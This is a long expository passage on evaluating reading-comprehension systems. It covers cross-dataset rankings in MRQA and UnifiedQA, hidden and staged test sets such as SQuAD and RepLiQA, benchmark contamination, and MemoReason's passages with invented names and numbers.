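The 12 extra datasets added little to the ranking of these systems, since new questions from the training datasets gave almost the same order. This may not hold for systems of more similar quality. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Perlitz and colleagues showing that measured agreement depends on which models researchers compare and whether they look at the whole ranking or only the top. Among MRQA's top four systems, one of the six pairs changed order, so τ was only 0.67.

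Scores could fall sharply on the extra datasets. D-Net averaged 84.1 on the training datasets but scored 53.5 on RACE. Both harder questions and unfamiliarity may contribute to such a drop. To estimate the effect of unfamiliarity, the organisers trained BERT-Large further on the development questions from each known test dataset. Its average rose by 4.6 points, well short of D-Net's 11.5-point lead.

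Datasets with the same artefacts would produce similar rankings, so high agreement between rankings doesn't show that the systems avoid shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues tested reliance on shortcuts more directly, using ten models trained on SQuAD. They ranked the models by their scores on each dataset, and separately by how little each model depended on five known shortcuts. The table shows how well the two rankings agreed for four of the datasets.

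| Dataset used to rank the models | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) |
|---|---|
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD itself | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 |

With only ten models, the difference between 0.75 and 0.70 means little. But scores on Natural Questions were almost no help in identifying which models relied on shortcuts, even though its questions come from a very different source. The researchers suspect that unusual formatting in the Natural Questions and SearchQA passages affected the scores. Averaging all five outside datasets gave 0.76, hardly better than NewsQA alone. Choosing an outside dataset that lacks a suspected artefact therefore seems more useful than adding as many datasets as possible.

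### What the shared format cost

MRQA required every answer to be a span copied from the passage, and cut each passage to its first 800 tokens. Fisch and colleagues chose spans because they are easier to score consistently than free text, and because turning a multiple-choice question into a span question is easier than inventing good wrong options for a span question. They also tried generating unanswerable questions automatically, but too many were faulty.

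The conversion removed much of what made some datasets distinctive:

- **Unanswerable questions.** The organisers discarded those in NewsQA and DuoRC, so a system never had to decide whether to abstain.
- **Answers that are not in the passage.** DROP lost its questions with calculated answers. When Talmor and Berant, whose work the next part covers, also limited DROP's training questions to spans, they could use only 33,573 of about 96,000.
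- **Answer options.** The organisers kept a multiple-choice question only if the right answer appeared in the passage, and then discarded the options.
- **Long or distracting texts.** HotpotQA lost the irrelevant paragraphs that had made its answers harder to find. For QAST, the organisers picked out by hand the part of an hour-long lecture that contained the answer.

Removing the options can also make a question ambiguous. Suppose a question about the museum passage is "Who helped to create the museum?" and the options are Ada Brandt, Neil Armstrong and two people the passage doesn't mention. Only Ada Brandt is right. Without the options, Tom Okafor is also a reasonable answer, but a system that gave it would get no credit. The organisers removed questions that referred to their options, such as "Which of the following...", and checked a random sample of the rest.

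In return, teams could run one program on all 18 datasets and compare the results on one scale. This is a good trade for comparing how well systems find stated answers in different kinds of text, but not for measuring calculation, abstention or inference. A score on MRQA's version of DROP or RACE should not be treated as a score on the original. Dataset makers who want to support both uses could publish the original alongside a converted version and report how many questions of each type the conversion removed.

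### MultiQA and UnifiedQA

MRQA's baselines followed the design of the system in *MultiQA* (Talmor and Berant, 2019), which studied transfer between ten datasets, using up to 75,000 training questions from each. Even when models were trained on the best other dataset for a given target, exact match was on average 31.5% lower than when they were trained on the target dataset itself.

TriviaQA's questions come with passages from several sources, so the researchers could isolate the effect of the passages by changing them and keeping the questions. A model trained and tested with Google search snippets scored 60.7, while one trained with Wikipedia articles scored 48.4 on the same test. The questions were of the same kind, so the 12-point difference came from training on a different type of text.

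Unfamiliar question formats can lower scores even more. WikiHop's questions are pairs of database terms rather than sentences, and the best model trained on another dataset scored only 12.6 on it. The same model reached 50.5 after further training on at most 15,000 WikiHop questions, so its low score was mostly due to the odd form of the questions.

Training on several datasets reduced one known weakness. A model trained on 375,000 questions from five datasets scored 73.1 F1 on SQuAD passages with Jia and Liang's misleading sentences added, compared with 66.3 for a similar model trained only on SQuAD. The first model was also trained on far more questions, so the variety of datasets may not explain the whole difference.

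Both projects used only span answers. In *UnifiedQA*, Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) instead trained one model on eight datasets in four formats: spans, free text, multiple choice and yes/no. The model receives the question, any options and any passage as plain text, and must infer from this what kind of answer to write. On 12 test sets it had not trained on, it averaged 60.7, while the best model trained on a single format averaged 45.8.

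Most of this lead comes from answering in the right form. Three of the 12 test sets have yes/no questions, on which random guessing would get about half the answers right. The model trained only on multiple-choice questions scored between 2.6 and 9.7 on them, so it must usually have written something other than yes or no. On the other nine test sets, UnifiedQA averaged 56.4 and the multiple-choice model 54.4.

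In a further test, the researchers left SQuAD 2.0 out of the training data, and UnifiedQA's score on it fell from 89.6 to 47.3, probably because no other training dataset had unanswerable questions. A model that reads well can therefore still score badly on an unfamiliar dataset if its training didn't cover the rules of the task.

### Language models with no single training set

MRQA's organisers knew which questions each system had trained on. Outsiders rarely know this about current language models, whose developers may have included training material for many kinds of test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish training on such material from contamination, because a model can benefit from training on similar questions without having seen any of the test items. They don't consider it malpractice, but it distorts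 comparisons between models that have had different amounts of this training.

A possible remedy is to fine-tune every model in the same way on each benchmark before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. When they tested the models as released, even benchmarks of similar skills gave contradictory rankings. After the fine-tuning, the rankings largely agreed, and a single number per model accounted for nearly all the variation in scores.

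As in MRQA, the systems have all trained on the same material, and their rankings carry over. This suggests that much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from unequal preparation. But fine-tuning on a dataset also teaches a model that dataset's artefacts, so the agreement is not evidence of better measurement. Zhang and colleagues accept that testing models as released is still useful for judging how they will perform in deployment.

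Even without fine-tuning, different benchmarks often measure much the same thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on two capability benchmarks agreed about as well when the benchmarks were supposed to measure different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, as when they were supposed to measure the same one. General ability may explain this, and the analysis did not control for it. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the main factor behind a large set of benchmark scores is often a proxy for model size.

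Desai and colleagues' study provides less evidence about reading comprehension in particular. They dropped BoolQ because the best model scored hardly better than the typical one. This left only two benchmarks in the comprehension group, and one of those, RAFT, tests text classification. They also dropped bAbI, partly because the prompt asked for a single word although 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two. Of the 53 models, 47 got all 52 wrong. Anyone assembling a collection of datasets should check for faults like this before treating a low score as evidence of poor reading.

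Scoring rules can also make similar tests rank models differently. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found that one underlying dimension explains 95% of the variation in scores. Yet two tests of the same skill, rating software vulnerabilities, produced quite different rankings of ten models (τ = 0.29). The tests use different methods to extract and score answers.

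Some evaluation suites still include reading comprehension. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a study of multilingual training data, uses datasets such as ARCD for Arabic and TQuADv2 for Turkish. The team preferred benchmarks with low noise, a consistent ordering of models and scores that improve steadily with more training. These criteria make comparisons more reliable, but they can exclude a dataset simply because it is too hard for the models being compared.

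Testing a language model on a second dataset is most informative when researchers know how the two datasets differ, which is easiest to ensure by changing one thing at a time, as in the TriviaQA experiment. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models the same articles in up to 18 languages, keeping the questions and answers in English. On the more demanding questions, F1 was 7.8 points lower with translated passages than with English ones, a drop of about 17%. If the researchers had compared separate English and Swahili datasets, they could not have told whether the language or the questions caused the difference.

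### Averages and profiles

An average over datasets gives each system a single rank. A profile lists the scores separately, or in a few groups, and can lead to a different choice. Two MRQA systems, BERT-cased-whole-word from the Allen Institute's Aristo team and CLER from Fuji Xerox, finished almost level:

| Test datasets | BERT-cased-whole-word | CLER |
|---|---|---|
| Eight with passages averaging under 350 tokens | 70.9 | 68.3 |
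| Four with passages averaging over 580 tokens | 56.9 | 61.8 |
| All 12 | 66.3 | 66.1 |

BERT-cased-whole-word has a slightly higher official average than CLER, and it scored higher on all eight datasets with shorter passages. CLER scored higher on three of the four datasets with longer passages, by about ten points on DuoRC and TextbookQA. This makes CLER the better choice for answering questions from long documents, despite its lower rank.

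The average favours the other system only because MRQA had twice as many datasets with short passages as with long ones. If the two groups counted equally, CLER would lead by 65.0 to 63.9. Leaving DROP out of the 12 datasets would also put CLER ahead.

A profile has weaknesses too. Passage length is only one way to group the 12 datasets, and some grouping will nearly always make a system look specialised. Small datasets also give noisy results. On BioProcess, an exact-match score of 60% has a margin of error of about 6.5 points. Researchers should therefore choose the groups before they see the results, and give the number of questions in each.

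An average makes sense when its weights match the mix of texts and questions a system will be used on. Otherwise it can mislead, as with UnifiedQA, where three yes/no datasets supplied most of the lead in the average. Where there is no natural mix, the main result should be the separate scores for each dataset, each shown beside the score for guessing or always abstaining.

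## RepLiQA and the problem of keeping a test set unseen

Scores on several datasets mean little if the systems, or the people who build them, already know the test questions. If researchers try many versions of a system on the same test set and keep the one that scores highest, their choices gradually fit that set, even if the system never trains on it. Another threat is contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data. Keeping a test set secret helps against both, but it also stops outsiders from checking the questions. The software company ServiceNow compromised by releasing RepLiQA, a dataset of questions about invented documents, in five parts between June 2024 and June 2025.

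### SQuAD's hidden test set

Reusing a test set to choose the best of many versions of a system inflates the reported score. Suppose 100 versions each have a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors are independent. On a test of 1,000 questions, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the highest will be about 83%. A team that publishes only that score overstates the system's accuracy by about three points. With 9,533 questions, the size of SQuAD 1.1's test set, the overstatement would be only about one point.

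SQuAD's makers never published its test questions. Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang (2017), in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab*, describe how teams can still get a score. A team uploads its program to CodaLab, an online platform, and runs it on the public development set. The organisers then rerun it on the hidden test set. Because the platform keeps the programs, the organisers can also run old systems on new questions.

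Teams can't read the questions, but they still learn their scores. In a paper on the leaderboards for the MS MARCO search tasks, Lin, Campos and colleagues (2022) warn that every submission leaks some information about the hidden data. SQuAD's test set received many submissions. In one Stanford course in 2017, 162 student teams competed on it within four weeks.

Keeping test sets secret also leads other researchers, such as Sen and Saffari in their audit, to use the development sets instead. Natural Questions, one of the five datasets they audited, has a hidden test set that Google uses to score official submissions. *Citation Failure* (2025), a study of how language models cite their sources, used the development questions of BoolQ and MuSiQue for the same reason.

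When researchers tune a system on the development set and report its results on the same set, that set has become their test set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) gives RoBERTa as an example. Its developers kept the version that scored best on the development data for a group of language tasks with hidden test labels, and reported that score.

To measure the harm, Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on two image tasks and three language tasks. Choosing a model's settings on the test set raised its score, but usually by less than other sources of chance variation, such as how the data was split. The rankings barely changed when every model had this advantage, but it was still unfair to compare a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on separate data.

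### New questions for old systems

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues tested whether years of competition had inflated SQuAD scores. They collected new questions and ran more than 100 leaderboard systems on them. They drew 48 new articles from the same list of 10,000 Wikipedia articles as SQuAD, using versions from around its release in June 2016. The crowdworkers had the same interface, instructions and time limits as those who wrote SQuAD's questions.

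The average F1 was 1.5 points lower on the new questions, and the order of the systems changed little. If researchers had tuned their systems to the old test set, the newest systems should have lost the most on the new one, and progress at the top should have flattened out. Neither happened to any great extent.

The best systems lost slightly more than the weak ones. XLNet, the top system, lost 2.7 points, while a version of BiDAF lost 0.7. People also lost 2.7 points, and they had not been tuned against the leaderboard for years. Slightly harder new questions, or less consistent reference answers for them, therefore seem a more likely explanation than overfitting.

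The hidden test set exposed some cheating, or at least carelessness. Three systems did much better on the development set than their test scores would predict, because their makers had trained them on the development questions.

Miller and colleagues also collected questions about three other kinds of text, with passages of similar length. The table shows how far F1 fell relative to the original SQuAD.

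| Source of new passages | Questions | Average drop for systems | Drop for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times articles | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit posts | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon product reviews | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The human participants were the researchers themselves, who each practised on 500 training questions and then answered about 1,000 questions from each set. They set a high standard for comparison, but the small drops in their scores show that the Reddit and Amazon questions were not much harder for a careful reader.

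This isolates the effect of unfamiliar text better than MRQA, where the question writers and instructions changed along with the passages. The researchers still could not explain the drops. Reddit and Amazon questions more often required world knowledge to connect their wording with the passage, but differences in reasoning, answer type and sentence structure accounted for little of the loss.

Systems that did better on SQuAD usually lost fewer points on other text. On the Amazon reviews, BERT-Large lost 11.9 points and a version of BiDAF lost 21.0. Progress on SQuAD therefore carried over, although all the systems still scored well below people. Delphi, an MRQA entry, scored higher on Reddit and Amazon than any system trained only on SQuAD.

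These results do not show that SQuAD is free of artefacts. The people who wrote the new questions also had the paragraph in front of them, so a system that matches words would do about as well on the new Wikipedia questions as on the old ones.

### Why separate scores make reuse riskier

One explanation for SQuAD's resilience is that researchers mostly react to clear new records and ignore small differences. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports several scores, because a system can then be the best in many different ways.

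If organisers report one overall score and announce only clear improvements, the number of test questions needed for reliable results grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If they report enough separate scores, it can grow with the square root. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked copies of four benchmark collections for language models. They submitted thousands of programs that chose at random which of two models should answer each question, then used the published results to build a final program. On average, the final program came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials when the leaderboard showed scores by task, and in 49% when it showed only new records in the overall score.

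The attacks used 2,048 to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. But their result conflicts with the advice to report separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions. Dataset makers could publish detailed results at any time for the development set, but only occasionally for the hidden set.

### How ServiceNow made RepLiQA

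Even if SQuAD's questions are hidden, a language model may have memorised the Wikipedia articles they are about. Avoiding this requires new passages as well as hidden questions.

Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024), in *RepLiQA*, describe how ServiceNow hired a data company to produce such passages. The work took about three months:

1. Between 80 and 90 writers invented documents of about 1,000 words on 17 topics, including local news, company policies and cybersecurity. They used random name generators and checked online that the names did not belong to real people, places or organisations.
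2. A program summarised each document. A second worker saw only the summary and wrote five questions.
3. A third worker looked for the answers in the full document. This worker copied out the paragraph that supported each answer, or marked the question as unanswerable.
4. A fourth worker checked the result. At first, the checkers rejected about 5–10% of the material.

One RepLiQA document describes a ransomware attack on the fictional Greenfield University in October 2023. Because the attack is invented, a model cannot know about it from its training.

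RepLiQA has 17,954 documents and 89,770 questions. About 20% of the questions are unanswerable because their writers, who had not read the full document, asked for something it did not contain. Nobody had to write an unanswerable question on purpose, so there is less reason to expect clues like the word "never", which can signal an unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0.

However, the summaries may not have prevented high overlap between questions and passages. The ten example summaries that the company produced for the researchers averaged 65% of the originals' word count, so question writers could have seen much of the original wording. Their questions also had to include names and other details that identified the document, which makes it easier to find the right passage by matching words.

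ServiceNow divided the documents at random into five splits, keeping the mix of topics the same:

| Split | Release date | Questions | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 June 2024 | 17,955 | 21.0% |
| 1 | 9 December 2024 | 17,955 | 21.0% |
| 2 | 10 February 2025 | 17,955 | 20.6% |
| 3 | 14 April 2025 | 17,955 | 20.6% |
| 4 | 9 June 2025 | 17,950 | 20.6% |

A model that has seen none of the splits should do about equally well on all of them. Monteiro and colleagues therefore define a "leakage gap":

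leakage gap = score on split 0 − score on the latest split

A clearly positive gap suggests that a model benefited from training on the older split. The splits are large enough that, given the standard errors in the 2024 test, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about one point.

### The test of 18 models in 2024

Monteiro and colleagues tested 18 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3, on split 0. For comparison, they tested 16 of them on TriviaQA with passages from Wikipedia. Their main measure was recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer.

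All 16 models had higher recall on TriviaQA than on RepLiQA. The gap ranged from 9 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 40 for Command R+, whose recall fell from 86.5 on TriviaQA to 46.4 on RepLiQA. The researchers took this as a sign that models rely on memory more than on reading.

But the answers also differ. TriviaQA's are usually a name or a short phrase, while RepLiQA's workers could add details after the direct answer. Models were prompted to answer as briefly as possible. If the reference is "The ransomware attack on Greenfield University" and a model answers "A ransomware attack", its recall is 40%, ignoring the articles. By F1, which also penalises unnecessary words, four of the 16 models did better on RepLiQA. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, scored 55.4 on RepLiQA and 33.2 on TriviaQA. The difference in scores between the datasets is therefore weak evidence about memory.

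A partial-input test gave much stronger evidence. Six of the models answered the questions again without the documents. The table shows their recall.

| Model | TriviaQA, with passage | TriviaQA, without | RepLiQA, with document | RepLiQA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.0 | 82.9 | 59.0 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 93.0 | 60.9 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 61.0 | 54.8 | 19.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.0 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 16.8 |
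| Mistral Small | 84.3 | 80.9 | 64.4 | 23.2 |
| Mistral Large | 86.8 | 88.1 | 72.3 | 26.5 |

On TriviaQA, only Llama 3 8B scored much lower without the passage, and GPT-4o scored higher. On RepLiQA, every model's score fell by at least 24 points without the passage. TriviaQA was a poor test of whether these models could read, because most of them could answer from memory.

Models score above zero without the documents partly because long answers include some of the right words by chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, has a recall of 34.7 but an F1 of only 11.8. Some questions are also guessable, because a document with invented names can still contain facts that are not new. One question asks what a banshee is an omen of in folklore, and the answer, death, is true outside the document too. Another asks what an invented doctor said about lack of sleep, and GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly answered without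 the document that it increases the risk of depression and anxiety.

GPT-4o may also have scored very low without documents because it declined to answer some questions rather than guess. The prompt included an instruction to reply "UNANSWERABLE" if the model didn't know the answer, and that reply gets zero recall on an answerable question.

Larger models were better at answering TriviaQA questions from memory, but not consistently better at reading RepLiQA. Mistral Large had higher recall than Mistral Small, while Command R+ had lower recall than the smaller Command R. Both rankings reverse under F1. GPT-4o's recall was only two points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, but its F1 was almost twice as high. The lack of a clear trend may therefore reflect the length of the models' answers more than how well they read. A better comparison would match each invented passage with a real one and ask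 the same kind of question about both.

### Pay and irregularities

Monteiro and colleagues published what the workers earned per document: 400 Indian rupees for writing it, 75 for its five questions, 75 for the answers and 70 for checking. The total of 620 rupees for 1–1.5 hours of work comes to about 410–620 rupees per hour, or $5.00–7.50 at the early 2024 rate of roughly 83 rupees to the dollar. The time excludes research, so the writers' real hourly pay was probably lower. The published times do not show how hourly pay differed between the four jobs.

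Pay for the whole dataset would have come to about 11.1 million rupees ($134,000), before the company's own charges. That is about $1.50 per question, twice as much per question as "Beat the AI", although the RepLiQA figure includes writing the documents.

Payment per document rewards speed. The workers who answered the questions earned about 18 cents per question, whether they found an answer or marked the question unanswerable. Someone who gave up early on a 1,000-word document lost no pay, so some of the questions marked unanswerable may have answers.

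The documents contain other signs of haste. In 130 of them, the writer left a placeholder such as "[Your Company]". Another 25 end with a note that the conclusion was omitted at the user's request or according to the instructions, although the company reported no such instruction. These notes look like language model output. The company said that its writers had not used a language model, and the researchers' check with detection software was inconclusive.

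If language models did write some of the documents, other models may find the contents easier to guess than a person's inventions. But the visible problems affect only about 1% of the documents. Models also scored low when they weren't given the documents, which suggests that guessing was not a major problem for the dataset as a whole.

### One test run counts as exposure

The ServiceNow team ran its models through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, so it treated split 0 as potentially leaked from late May 2024, before publishing any of the dataset. Ten documents had already gone through online services in January 2024, and the team put all ten in split 0.

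SQuAD's organisers avoided this problem because teams submitted their programs to them. Companies usually keep proprietary models on their own computers, so evaluators have to send the questions to the companies. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that the companies then receive the questions in plain text. They may promise not to store the questions, but a mistake could still put them into later training data.

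Some researchers propose technical safeguards. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes running tests inside secure hardware, which isolates a program and lets others verify what it ran. The evaluator and the model's owner then don't have to trust each other with their data. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a commit-and-reveal scheme. In such schemes, someone publishes a digital fingerprint of a file and releases the file later, so others can check that it hasn't changed. This can make secret testing more accountable, but a fingerprint cannot show that the reference answers are right.

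RepLiQA's staged release delayed contamination but did not prevent it. The licence permits training on the data, so the team could only ask people not to. *Highlight & Summarize* (2025), a study of safer document search, tested its system on split 3, the newest at the time, and fine-tuned one of its models on another split. This was a reasonable use of a public dataset, but it shows that test questions can quickly become training material.

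By December 2026, even the last split had been public for almost 18 months. A leakage gap of zero is no longer reassuring for a new model, because the model may have trained on both splits being compared.

### What recent leaks do to scores

Test questions can leak into training data by accident. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports one such leak. The developers meant to train the model only on the training questions of 25 language benchmarks. The science test GPQA has no training questions, but its only file is labelled "train", so their program included the whole test. The model's GPQA score did not jump during training, and nothing else in the training results revealed the mistake.

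The effect of a leak depends on how often a model sees the questions and when. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added copies of a maths test to the initial training data of small models. Up to about ten copies made little difference to scores, while around 100 raised them to the maximum. Fewer copies may be enough to raise scores if the model sees them later in training. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model fine-tuned on data that included three copies of six benchmarks scored 53.3% on average, compared with 42.5% after fine-tuning on a similar amount of clean data.

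Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for leaks in four public models that had received only this initial training. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it continue writing after its answer. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a science test, this way. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, the model's average score over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four.

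The reading datasets seem less affected. The models reproduced 1.9–3.3% of DROP and at most 0.3% of TriviaQA. But a DROP item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the entire passage, the question and the answer, so the count excludes items for which a model remembered only the question and answer. Giving no credit for leaked questions also penalises models harshly, because they might have answered some of them correctly anyway.

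Other detection methods are less direct and often unreliable. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested several on OLMo 2, a model whose training data is known. None could reliably distinguish benchmark questions the model had trained on from those it had not. Results can also depend on a single setting. *HRM-Text* (2026) searched its training data for strings of words that also appear in test questions. For its larger model, DROP showed signs of contamination when matches had to be 13 tokens long, but not when they had to be 20.

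### Secret, staged and renewed test sets

Contamination is hard to detect afterwards, so it is better to prevent it. Dataset makers can keep a test set secret, release it in stages or regularly replace it with new questions, as OKBench does.

| Test set | Who can audit it | Who must be trusted | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret (SQuAD) | Only the organisers | The organisers, and the owners of any model tested through an online service | Until it leaks or becomes too easy |
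| Staged (RepLiQA) | Anyone, after each release | The same people before a release, and all model developers after it | Until soon after the last release |
| Renewed (OKBench) | Anyone, after each edition appears | Whoever writes and checks the new questions | As long as someone pays for new editions |

Keeping a test set secret does not keep it difficult. By June 2021, the best system on Stanford's SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard scored almost four F1 points higher than humans, even though the test questions were still secret.

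Unlike a wholly secret test, staged release let outsiders estimate the quality of the unreleased splits by inspecting split 0, because ServiceNow had assigned documents to the splits at random. For example, 31 of the 130 documents with placeholders are in split 0. They make up 0.9% of that split, close to the 0.7% in the whole dataset.

A test set can be renewed indefinitely, but *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) notes that renewal is expensive and that new data can leak just as the old did. New editions may also differ in difficulty. Even when Miller and colleagues closely copied SQuAD's procedure, the average score changed by 1.5 points. If one model is tested on the March edition and another on the June edition, a difference of that size is weak evidence of which model reads better.

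For a new dataset of invented passages, a combination of methods seems best. The makers could create all the passages at once, divide them at random and publish one part immediately so that others can look for mistakes. They could test models with public weights on their own computers to keep the hidden questions secret. They could test all the proprietary models on a hidden part in a single, simultaneous round, and then publish that part. It should no longer count as unseen after that round.

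## MemoReason and passages with invented names and numbers

Invented passages stop a model from answering from memory, but a low score on them doesn't show how much the model normally relies on memory. When ServiceNow's researchers compared RepLiQA with TriviaQA, the questions and answers differed as well as the passages. Suppose a model scores 85% on a dataset about real people and 70% on a different dataset about invented people. If it would score 80% on the original questions with the names changed, only five points of the gap come from familiarity. The other ten come from harder questions. For two sets of questions, A and B:

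real A − invented B = (real A − invented A) + (invented A − invented B)

Researchers can isolate the effect of familiarity by asking the same questions about a real passage and a copy with invented names and numbers. Only the difference between the two scores measures familiarity. Tighidet and colleagues built MemoReason this way. They point out that CofCA, an earlier dataset with altered facts, used different questions for its real and altered passages, so researchers cannot separate familiarity from difficulty in its results.

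### From a real passage to an invented one

MemoReason starts from 100 texts on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo programme and Toyota. Most are introductions to Wikipedia articles, which the models had very probably seen in training. Each text has 12 questions, one for each combination of four tasks and three kinds of answer. The tasks are finding a stated fact, calculating, reasoning about dates and drawing other inferences. The right answer changes with the invented details, stays the same, or is missing from the passage, in which case the model should abstain.

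To turn a text into a template, the team labelled every name, number and date with its type, so that a program could replace a city with a city and a year with a year. One published example is about an invented country called Velanthor. The original is evidently Wikipedia's introduction to France:

| Detail | Real passage | Invented passage |
|---|---|---|
| Country | France | Velanthor |
| Year of liberation | 1944 | 1938 |
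| Short-lived state that followed | Fourth Republic | Tessarine Commonwealth |
| War during which it ended | Algerian War | Telvoran Conflict |
| Present system of government | Fifth Republic | Sovereign Pact Stability Council |
| Year it began | 1958 | 1949 |
| Founder | Charles de Gaulle | Tarvien Molquesp |

The question is how many years passed between the liberation and the start of the present system. The template stores the answer as a formula, the later year minus the earlier one, which gives 14 for France and 11 for Velanthor.

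Choosing the new values independently would soon produce nonsense, so each template has rules for them:

- If a text reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new total must still equal the sum of its parts.
- If someone was "among the 10 selected players", the new number must be at least 2.
- Events must stay in the same order, and if one happened a year after another, the gap must remain one year.
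- New numbers must stay fairly close to the originals, so that nobody lives to 800.

A program then finds numbers and dates that satisfy all the rules. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the names, and the team searched Wikipedia and the web to make sure the names didn't already exist. The team also made descriptions such as "the greatest sprinter" vaguer, because they would reveal the original. MemoReason has ten invented versions of each text, which gives 12,000 invented items to compare with its 1,200 real ones.

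### Results for nine models

The table gives accuracy on all the questions, then two figures for reasoning questions whose answers change with the passage. These questions require calculation, reasoning about dates or other inferences.

| Model | Real passages | Invented passages | Errors multiplied by | Reasoning: change in points | Reasoning: failures repeating the real answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
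| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | 1.78 | −7.8 | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.67% | 90.28% | 1.53 | −8.0 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.75% | 88.80% | 1.36 | −6.6 | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.75% | 87.65% | 1.34 | −7.0 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.08% | 86.34% | 1.25 | −6.5 | 2.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87.25% | 85.91% | 1.11 | −6.5 | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.25% | 76.88% | 1.06 | −6.6 | 3.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | 1.28 | −8.1 | 1.0% |
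| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.25% | 66.42% | 1.09 | −7.8 | 2.5% |

All nine models did significantly worse on the reasoning questions whose answers changed, but only three did significantly worse on those whose answers stayed the same. If unfamiliar names simply made a passage harder to read, we would expect similar drops on both groups of questions, although the groups may differ in other ways.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate model on both kinds of passage, but its error rate rose from 4.33% on the real passages to 7.70% on those with invented names and numbers, a factor of 1.78. This is the largest relative increase in the table, partly because Claude made so few errors on the real passages. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell by almost exactly as many percentage points, but its error rate rose by a factor of only 1.53.

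Llama-3.1-8B's overall score fell by only 1.37 points, less than half as much as Claude's. But it got 23% of the invented items wrong, three times as many as Claude. It also lost 6.6 points on the reasoning questions whose answers changed, as many as the much more accurate Qwen3.5-27B. Its overall drop was small partly because it did slightly better on some of the other questions when the passages were invented. A program that always abstains would show no drop, so the drop is useful only alongside accuracy on the invented passages.

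### What the errors say about recall

Tighidet and colleagues report that only 1.0–3.2% of the models' failures on reasoning questions repeated the real-world answer. This suggests that most of the drops don't come from models recalling a stored answer instead of reasoning. For example, a model that recalled the answer for France when asked about Velanthor would answer 14, but OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 9, which is wrong for both countries.

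These percentages are probably too low, because they appear to be averages over all 300 questions, with a zero for every question that a model never got wrong. Claude's published rate for questions about stated facts is 1.0%, but 1.0% of its 41 failures would be less than half an answer. On reasoning questions, an average of 2.0% over 300 questions with ten versions each allows at most about 60 repeated answers among Claude's 325 failures, or 19%. The same calculation gives a maximum below 19% for each of the other eight models, so simple recall still can't explain most of the errors.

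But recall could have helped on the real passages without causing errors on the invented ones. A model that misreads the passage about France may still remember the right answer, but it has no answer to remember for Velanthor, so misreading that passage leads to some other wrong answer. To test whether familiar names would prompt models to repeat the real answers, the team kept the names and changed only the numbers and dates. In four models, the share of failures that repeated the real answer was still only 2.0–3.2%, though this is apparently understated in the same way.

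Memory could also interfere partway through the reasoning. If the passage kept the name France but changed the years to 1938 and 1949, a model might take 1949 from the passage but use the remembered 1944 in place of 1938. It would then answer 5, which would not count as repeating the real answer. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how conflicts between supplied and remembered facts can cause errors in later reasoning. MemoReason grades only final answers, so it cannot show how often this happens.

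More exposure to a name doesn't seem to make the drop larger. The team counted how often the replaced names appeared in OLMo-3-7B-Think's training data and found no clear relationship with the model's drop on each text (a correlation of −0.10).

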